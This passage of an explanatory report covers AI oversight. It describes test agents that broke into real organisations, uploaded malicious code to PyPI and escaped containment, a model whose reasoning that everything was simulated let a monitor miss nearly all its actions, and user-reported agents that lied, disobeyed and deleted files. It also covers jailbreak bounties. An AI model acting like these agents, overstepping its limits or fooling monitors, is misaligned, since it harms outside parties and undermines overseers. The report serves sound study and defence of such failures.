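Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other systems that may have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the original session, a matching copy of the code, examples of past replies and read-only access to network services. A judging model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as chance. When the imitating model didn't have those aids, the judging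 model chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time.

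## Agents that broke into real systems: logs that were searched months later

OpenAI simulated its agents' tools because an unreleased model working on live systems could do real damage. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests, rather than during customer use. These cases are still useful because the developers had about as much visibility as they could want. No customer's privacy was at stake, and the logs contained the models' commands and much of their written reasoning. Even so, Anthropic learned of its earliest case about seven months after it happened.

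In most of these tests, the model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The testers switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking requests to measure what the models could do. They usually intended to keep the models off the internet.

### Who noticed the break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and in July a combination of alerts revealed an intruder. By the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had removed the intruder, replaced the affected credentials and informed the police. It knew that an AI agent system had carried out the attack, but not whose model the system used.

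The company's investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands, so the investigators ran an open-weight model on their own machines instead.

The intruders were OpenAI models looking for the answers to a security test. They had compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that its staff had seen signs of trouble well before that:

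- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared software store, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Staff traced it to a security test and advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' heavy activity had crashed the software store, staff found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and security tests resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents began getting out again.

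OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how significant the agents' messages were. Its monitoring had produced several useful signals, but nobody connected them or reported them to senior enough people.

On 17 July, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. A new internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to some Hugging Face credentials. When they contacted Hugging Face again the next day, it said it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on Hugging Face's systems.

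### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had done anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, the company began its search on 23 July and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found suspicious runs on the first day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs. The earliest dated from April.

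All three incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data.
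- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the code, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. PyPI's security systems had removed the malicious code in less than an hour, but Anthropic learned of the upload only when it searched its own records.

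On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test had also let OpenAI's models reach the internet. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of them had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. So two developers had relied on the same tester to keep their models contained.

Anthropic's first search had also missed a fourth incident. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It was in one of several additional runs with internet access that they discovered. In that run, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the task going. The model then broke into another organisation's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic therefore counted four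 incidents and seven runs in the assessment it published in September.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out the 9.2 million, or about 2%, that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as serious. This search provides much better evidence than the July one, though it still depends on Claude recognising what other copies of Claude did wrong.

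Anthropic could look back to January only because it had kept the transcripts, which it would not have done with most customers' conversations.

### Why nobody had looked

Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had a gap in its monitoring of evaluations, especially those run by outsiders. It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated checks on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

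Only six of the 141,006 runs were bad, so even a random 10% sample would have had just a 47% chance of including at least one. A person or program reading the transcript would also have had to realise that the systems under attack were real.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a similar problem much faster. It had deliberately given models internet access for a test that began on 25 July. Three days later, its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute identified 19 occasions when models had gone beyond the test's limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It may have been especially alert that week, because OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face break-in only days earlier. But network traffic is useful to monitor in such tests, because a connection to an outside system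 is suspicious regardless of how the model describes it.

Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed unexpected traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He complained in September that the company had not answered when he first asked. In July, Anthropic had said that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until the search, and that both could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. This doesn't rule out that someone saw a warning sign and didn't recognise it, as happened at OpenAI.

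The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questioned Anthropic's confidence that it would notice if its models began seriously misbehaving, because it had missed these intrusions until OpenAI disclosed its own. His question is a good one, although he wrongly described all 141,006 runs as having open internet access. That figure was the number of runs Anthropic had checked.

### What the transcripts could not settle

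In July, Anthropic said that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, the company regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

The most worrying case was Mythos 5, which kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of the model the tool results that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

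The researchers also added evidence that the internet was real and restarted the run from two early points. The model became more likely to acknowledge this, but not much less likely to continue. It abandoned its original route to uploading the code only when it was told outright in a message that the machine was live and on the public internet. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The company found no sign that any of the models had pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they had done.

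This affects monitoring, because many monitors read a model's reasoning along with its actions. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, apparently because the reasoning described everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. But the monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written in its reasoning that it was causing harm.

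### The missed warning before release, and the new monitoring

Anthropic audits its models for misbehaviour before release, but says these audits did not warn it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tested the models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

Anthropic had a weaker hint of trouble before it released Mythos 5. It had trained two versions of the model, one with some early exercises designed to teach it to accept limits and stop. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. Anthropic had given people's preference for a model more weight than a faint warning sign, as OpenAI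 did with its flattering update to GPT-4o.

Anthropic has since added simulated versions of the incidents to its audits. In a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the software running the exercise is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

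Anthropic also added a classifier that monitors models while they are running for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier can block an action, end the task and alert a person. The company extended its later review of transcripts to most other internal work by its agents. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check that the environment is sealed, tell the model which systems it may attack, and monitor its activity continuously.

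Anthropic reports that the new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. They should at least do that, but the company built them after it knew what had gone wrong, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar problem. In October 2026, after reviewing the company's August risk report, METR concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was probably weaker than the public evidence suggested.

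### Eleven months of contractor traffic

The same risk report disclosed another gap, covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not work on contractors' chats with Anthropic's models. Anthropic hires these contractors through outside companies to talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

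A setting intended for internal use had turned off the blocking. It had also stopped the system from recording flags or sending them for review, so nobody monitoring the flags would have seen anything unusual. Anthropic still had the conversations, but it would have needed a reason to search them.

After learning of the gap, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message the contractors had sent. The model identified 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts picked at random. They found a few conversations on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

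This makes it unlikely that the gap caused serious harm, although that depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic concluded that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely to exist. Its previous risk report, in February, did not cover the contractors' platforms.

In a separate case on the same platforms, an outsider tipped off Anthropic in April 2026 that a few contractors were using its models for unauthorised work. They had been able to do so for several weeks, including about two with access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

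### Released agents and the posts of their users

Released models normally run with safeguards that these tests lacked. Anthropic found that the hacking classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents it reported in July. But customers give released agents access to their email, files and code, and an agent can do harm there without doing anything that looks like hacking. The developer may see little of this, particularly when the agent works on the customer's own computer. Customers may notice the harm themselves, for example when files are missing, and they sometimes post the transcript online.

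The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, used such posts to study what it calls scheming, which includes lying to users and disobeying them. The UK's AI Security Institute funded the work. The think tank collected more than 183,420 transcripts of chatbot conversations and command-line sessions shared on X. It found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) lists examples, including agents that deleted emails and files without permission. Common Dreams notes that the cases came from users' own reports.

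These posts are good evidence that released agents sometimes do such things, and they cover many developers' products. They can also reveal problems in places where a developer has promised not to look. But individual posts need checking, since a user can fake a screenshot or leave out the instruction that explains what the agent did.

The posts are much less useful for estimating how often agents scheme. People share transcripts because something interesting happened, and nobody knows how many uneventful ones they didn't share. The figure of about 0.4% from dividing 698 by 183,420 is therefore not the share of conversations in which agents scheme.

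The rise is also hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people run one million agent sessions in October and one in 10,000 goes badly wrong. If a fifth of the affected users post about it, there will be 20 posts. If people run five million sessions in March and nothing else changes, there will be 100 posts, even though the agents are no worse. The number of people harmed would still have risen fivefold. Growing interest in the subject could also lead to more posts without any more incidents.

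Other biases make the count too low. Users can't report a deception they haven't noticed, and employees may be barred from publishing transcripts from work. A developer could estimate the rate much better by searching a random sample of its own traffic for the behaviour described in the posts, where it has kept the conversations and is allowed to read them.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and more selective. It lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and scores each for how far the agent overstepped and how much it tried to conceal. Twenty-five involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue,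 so this is only partly encouraging for developers that search their logs late.

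## Bounties on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and other outside reports

Most people who posted transcripts of misbehaving agents had run into the problem by accident. Software companies have long used bug bounties to pay people who deliberately look for security flaws and report them. Anthropic and OpenAI now also pay for some jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards.

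### Anthropic's classifiers

In summer 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden questions. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, it invited testers to attack a prototype of its "constitutional classifiers", which it had trained on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break the safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To succeed, a tester had to use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody did. But the prototype safeguard refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a more practical version.

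Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak counted, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because it thinks they pose the greatest risk of real harm. That is a sensible priority, but an attacker could also use one jailbreak for some questions and another for the rest.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break the classifiers, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. The same number got past the first question, so the count may leave out people who didn't.

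Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, succeeded in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. It had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 two days into the test, and it eventually paid the four $55,000 in total. That is about $15 per hour of all the participants' combined time, although nearly all of them got nothing.

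Anthropic says the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though normally it could investigate users who kept triggering them and close the gaps those users found. But a real attacker can take longer than a week, and all the successes came near the end of the test.

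Anthropic's next programme, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), was again by invitation. It paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers that the company had not yet released. When the programme ended in May 2025, Anthropic gave no results, and the participants moved on to testing Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums, at least those that could produce information about biological threats.

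Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says a later system is more robust and refuses far fewer harmless questions. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports that testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,700 hours. This is weaker evidence of progress than it sounds, because testers who could find one every 3,700 hours on average, as in the public test, would still have about a 63% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The paper also measures how often testers found any weakness and how quickly they found the first. These measures are more informative, and the new system did best on both.

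### OpenAI's biology and safety bounties

OpenAI's biology bounties have similar goals but much stricter secrecy. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (July 2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get ChatGPT agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions. It also offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several jailbreaks, which partly addresses Willison's objection. OpenAI chose participants from a list of trusted testers and from new applicants. All participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and all communications.

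OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept these rewards and added a rule that a winning prompt must not set off moderation. By April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had cut the challenge to five questions and dropped the prize for using several jailbreaks, though OpenAI could still pay for partial wins. That July, OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

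OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people took part in any of these rounds, how long they spent, or whether anyone won. The higher reward could mean that jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that OpenAI wanted more people to look. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but a developer can still publish the number of participants, their hours and their successes, as Anthropic did. A tester bound by OpenAI's agreement also can't warn another developer whose model may have the same weakness.

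In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which excludes jailbreaks. It covers agents that leak a user's data or take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to get around account restrictions such as bans. The last category would include ways for a banned user to return undetected, as Van Rootselaar did.

This programme pays up to $7,500, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. The maximum for security flaws was then $100,000, and in November OpenAI raised it to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A skilled tester looking for income therefore has a reason to prefer security work.

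OpenAI has also rewarded far more security flaws than safety flaws. By March 2026, it had rewarded 409 security flaws in about three years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts only six rewarded safety flaws and a recent average payment of $250, the minimum. The post dates the safety programme to July 2025, before its public launch. According to the post, the most likely explanation for these low figures is that OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust, but too few people may know about the bounty, or OpenAI may define a valid finding narrowly to save money.

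The same post criticises a rule that an attack must work at least half the time to earn a reward. OpenAI applies this rule to attacks in which hidden text, for example on a web page, takes over somebody's agent. The rule helps engineers reproduce a fault and check the repair. But an attack that worked once in 20 tries would not qualify for a reward, even though it would take over about 500 agents if 10,000 encountered it.

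### What a bounty can measure

A bounty tests whether a motivated person can produce a failure that the developer has defined in advance. It works well for testing safeguards against determined attackers because it attracts people with methods the developer hasn't thought of. If someone succeeds, the developer knows that the safeguard can fail.

A jailbreak bounty can't measure how often ordinary users encounter a failure. Someone who breaks a classifier after 40 hours of trying has found a serious weakness, but most users may never encounter it. The bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 affected many people who were using it to write code, and a jailbreak bounty would not have paid them for reporting the problem.

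A bounty's scope matters just as much, because a developer can run an excellent bounty on biological weapons and learn nothing about users in a mental health crisis. GPT-4o's flattery didn't breach a security boundary, and no single prompt triggered it. OpenAI's safety bounty might consider such a problem case by case, but only if the report showed a direct path to harm and a specific fix.

### The report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

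Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Neither document says whether Amazon's researchers had told Anthropic first.

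Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests. Customers regained access to the model on 1 July.

In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) reported that 11 jailbreaks already known to 0DIN, a firm that runs bounties on AI models, worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The firm had found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8, so the safeguards had improved a lot. 0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks are common, and its counts don't distinguish trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones.

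Public claims can also be wrong. SecurityWeek reported that when a researcher published what he presented as dangerous output from Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the model hadn't produced some of it and that the rest was general information that was already public. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got truly dangerous material past the safeguards.

Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for reports of hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5, and promised to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The Anthropic draft runs from 0 to 4 and considers four things:

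- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall. Amazon's finding would probably score at or near zero, which supports the position Anthropic had taken in its dispute with the government. Because scores are relative to existing tools, a jailbreak's score can fall when other companies' models become more dangerous, even if the jailbroken model gives the same answers.

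A shared scale would still have been useful in June, because the government, Amazon and Anthropic could at least have argued about the same four points before anyone withdrew the model.

### Researchers who test without permission

A developer's terms usually forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. A researcher who does so without permission may lose their account and, in the United States, could face a claim under computer-crime or copyright law. As a result, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or report them to only one developer when several are affected.

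In March 2025, more than 30 researchers proposed a three-part remedy. "Right now it's a little bit of the Wild West," their lead author, Shayne Longpre of MIT, said in an article excerpted in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*.

Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* describes a proposed standard form for reporting flaws, along with rules for researchers. The form borrows from software security and is meant to help developers reproduce flaws and decide which to handle first. The rules require researchers to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly.

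They also want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who keep to the rules. And they want a shared system that passes a report to every developer it may affect. HackerOne, whose business would probably benefit, supports these ideas because a flaw in one general-purpose model can carry over to others.

The group has since tested its ideas with hundreds of people at the hacker conference DEF CON and built a working demonstration, FLARE-AI, according to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. But in August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. They think this is a wasted opportunity, since companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it.

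One practical objection is that developers would get more reports than they can read, especially now that a language model can write a convincing false report in seconds. Anthropic kept its May 2025 bounty small so that it could answer participants quickly. OpenAI pays more for good reports, particularly those that reliably demonstrate the flaw. A standard form would make reports easier to sort, but someone would still have to check whether each flaw was real.

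But developers can't easily do without human reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. That figure is stronger evidence for human reporting in general than for bounties.

Sharing reports also creates a security risk. If ten companies receive a working jailbreak, many more people could leak it, and some of the companies may need months to fix it. A coordinator could reduce the risk by sending full details only to developers whose models fail a test and delaying publication until they have had time to respond. Some risk would remain, and it might be right never to publish a jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons.

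A safe harbour protects people who stop once they have confirmed a flaw and then report it. Attackers could also pretend to be researchers, as GTG-1002's operators did when they told Claude they were testing defences, but they are unlikely to stop there or report the flaw. A developer that offers a safe harbour can still keep its classifiers on and refuse to answer dangerous questions.

### When duplicate reports are the evidence

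If 500 people send in the same jailbreak, the developer needs only one report to start a repair. The other 499 are mostly extra work, and bounties discourage such duplicates by paying only the first finder. When ordinary users keep running into a fault, however, repeated reports are useful evidence that it is common.

In 2025, Jessica Dai and colleagues proposed aggregated individual reporting, in which people who use a particular AI system report experiences that seem wrong to them, and analysts combine the reports over time to look for patterns. A person doesn't need to prove that the system is faulty or know that anyone else has had the same problem.

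Suppose a tutoring service has 100,000 users, 10,000 of whom write in Spanish. It receives 200 complaints about wrong answers, 60 of them from Spanish speakers. That is 0.6% of the Spanish speakers and about 0.16% of everyone else. The service may be giving worse answers in Spanish, or Spanish speakers may be more willing to complain. Willingness alone would explain the gap only if Spanish speakers were nearly four times as likely as other users to report the same problem. If that seems implausible, the developer has good reason to test the service's answers in Spanish, even though no single complaint would have shown the pattern.

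This might have helped Anthropic in August 2025, when complaints about Claude seemed to contradict one another. The company might have noticed the misrouted requests sooner if it had matched each complaint with the time of the request and the type of server that handled it. Users couldn't have supplied the server type, so the method works best when the developer links reports to its own records.

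It is also easier to manipulate than a bounty, because a rival or an angry online group could send hundreds of false complaints. The developer could accept reports only from verified accounts, but that would exclude people harmed by a system they don't use, such as a job applicant whose CV a model misjudged.

### Which developers disclose their channels

In a survey published in July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues looked at the public safety frameworks of 11 developers. Eight clearly mentioned bug bounties, and six clearly mentioned a channel for outside reports. In the table, "unclear" means a vague or general commitment, and a dash means no mention.

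| Developer | Channel for reports | Bug bounty | Escalation or whistleblowing by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | – |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | – | Yes | – |
| G42 | Yes | – | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | – | Yes | – |
| Magic | – | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta | – | Unclear | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | – |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | – | Unclear | Yes |

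The count of eight is approximate. The survey's descriptions of Magic and NVIDIA mention ways to submit vulnerabilities but no payment, while its description of xAI does mention bounties. A dash doesn't mean a company has no channel, because the survey covers only what the companies have published.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, perhaps partly because the indicators had changed and the index included new companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

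Anthropic satisfied all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did. One of the two was for AI bug bounties, even though Anthropic had by then published detailed results from a public test and OpenAI's biology bounties were under non-disclosure agreements. Wan and colleagues gathered Anthropic's information themselves because the company hadn't submitted a report, so the score may partly reflect what they could find. They also found that companies were especially secretive about how people used their models after release and what effects the models had.

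## Zero data retention and Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many banks, law firms and other regulated companies want zero data retention (ZDR) when they use a developer's model. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering ZDR on its most capable models so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. Customers objected, and by September the company had partly reversed the decision.

### What zero retention deletes, and what it leaves

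Under zero data retention, the developer still analyses prompts and responses before discarding them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, so a classifier can block a request as it arrives. But the developer can't reread last week's prompts after a tip-off or run a new classifier over them.

Besides classifier scores and other metadata, OpenAI can keep some of a ZDR customer's content. It scans uploaded images and files for child sexual abuse material and, regardless of the contract, keeps any image that a classifier flags as a possible case so that a person can review it. Files and conversations that the customer chooses to store on OpenAI's servers may also stay there until the customer deletes them.

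OpenAI has five arrangements for its API:

| Arrangement | Prompts and answers in the abuse logs | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Kept for up to 30 days | Every customer |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Left out, but the customer can still use features that store data | Customers who apply and are approved |
| ZDR | Left out, and OpenAI ignores requests to store a response | Customers who apply and are approved |
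| Safety Retention | Kept, and open to human review, if a classifier flags them | Specific customers, when OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks |
| Private Retention | Kept in encrypted form, with no human review unless the law requires it | Specific customers, for models OpenAI has withdrawn from ZDR |

OpenAI doesn't publish its full criteria for approval. An approved customer accepts responsibility for making sure its own users follow OpenAI's policies, so the customer, which holds the data, also takes on some of the work of finding misuse.

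Safety Retention lets OpenAI withdraw privacy from one suspicious customer without changing the terms for everyone. But OpenAI first needs a reason to suspect the customer, and it has to give written notice, which could alert a dishonest customer. OpenAI also keeps only flagged text, and an attacker who split a job into innocent-looking pieces, as the espionage group GTG-1002 did with Claude, might leave very little of it.

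Some customers may end up with less logging and monitoring than they would have chosen because they want their data stored in a particular country. To have OpenAI store its data in Japan or Canada, for instance, a company must first get approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring or ZDR.

Neither OpenAI's documentation nor Anthropic's announcements about retention give the share of traffic that runs under ZDR. This gap is important because ZDR could hide 1% of a developer's business use or half of it.

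### What Anthropic required from 9 June

In March 2026, Anthropic finished an internal report on how different retention policies could improve its safeguards. In May, it announced a major project to change its data retention practices for "certain future models".

The new rule took effect on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said it would keep every prompt and output for 30 days when customers used Fable 5, Mythos 5 (the same underlying model with fewer safeguards) or later models of similar ability. The rule changed the terms only for organisations with ZDR, not for consumers or ordinary business customers. Organisations with ZDR could keep it for older models and turn on retention only in the workspaces where they wanted the new ones.

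The rule also covered customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the retained data stayed with the cloud company, so those customers did not have to hand their records to another company. But if an attacker used both clouds, the evidence would be split between two companies.

By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the retained conversations. A small set of approved reviewers could open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Anthropic deleted the data automatically after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required keeping it. Eligible customers could hold the encryption keys themselves and get their own record of who had opened their conversations.

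Anthropic wanted the data mainly to look for patterns across requests that would help it catch state espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gave another example: some of the misuse the company had seen over the previous months involved business customers' stolen credentials.

The best argument against exempting trusted companies is that their credentials can be stolen. A developer may grant a bank ZDR because it has vetted the bank and considers it low-risk, but someone who steals the bank's API key gets the same privacy without being vetted. Each of the thief's requests may look ordinary, as Help Net Security points out. The developer would have to notice a change in how the account is used, which requires some record of the bank's normal use. The bank may want this monitoring as much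 as the developer does, since it is also a victim of the theft.

### How twenty weak signals become a strong one

A simple calculation shows what a developer can gain by linking requests. Assume, purely for illustration, that one account is misusing the model for every 100,000 that are not. Assume also that a certain kind of request, such as a question about an unusual way to hide network traffic, is twice as likely to come from a misused account as from an innocent one. Each such request then doubles the odds of misuse. After *n* of them,

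odds of misuse = (1 / 100,000) × 2ⁿ.

| Linked requests | Odds of misuse |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 100,000 |
| 1 | 1 to 50,000 |
| 5 | 1 to 3,125 |
| 10 | about 1 to 98 |
| 15 | about 1 to 3 |
| 20 | about 10 to 1 |

If a developer judges each request alone, its estimate of the odds of misuse never rises above 1 to 50,000, which is far too low to act on. If it can connect all 20 requests, the probability of misuse is about 91%, which easily justifies an investigation.

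The calculation fails if the developer can't link the requests. An attacker who divides 20 requests equally among four accounts leaves each account with odds of 1 to 3,125. An attacker can also spread requests over time. If the developer deletes everything after 30 days, someone who sends one suspicious request every three days never has more than about ten on record, so the odds stay near 1 to 98. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic argued for keeping data for a "meaningful period of time" but never explained why it chose 30 days. A longer period would let the developer catch attackers who wait longer between requests, but it would also leave more data to steal.

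The formula also works only if the requests are independent among innocent accounts and among misused ones, which is often untrue. If a student rewords one question 20 times because the answers are unclear, the last 19 versions add little to what the first one revealed, yet the formula would still put the odds at 10 to 1.

Professionals cause a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 innocent accounts belong to security testers, who send these requests as often as attackers do. After seeing more requests, the developer may eventually rule out everyone else but not the testers, so the odds that an account is the attacker's never get better than 1 to 100. To tell the attacker from the testers, the developer would need other evidence, such as who the targets were or whether the customer had a contract to test them.

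This calculation needs only a score for each request, which both OpenAI and Anthropic can keep under ZDR, so customers could fairly object that it doesn't justify keeping their text. But a score covers only what the classifier was set to detect at the time. With the text, an investigator can also tell whether 20 requests were one question reworded, or search old traffic for a method the company has only just learned about. GTG-1002's tasks each looked reasonable, so their scores might have revealed very little without someone reading the tasks together.

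### The customers' case

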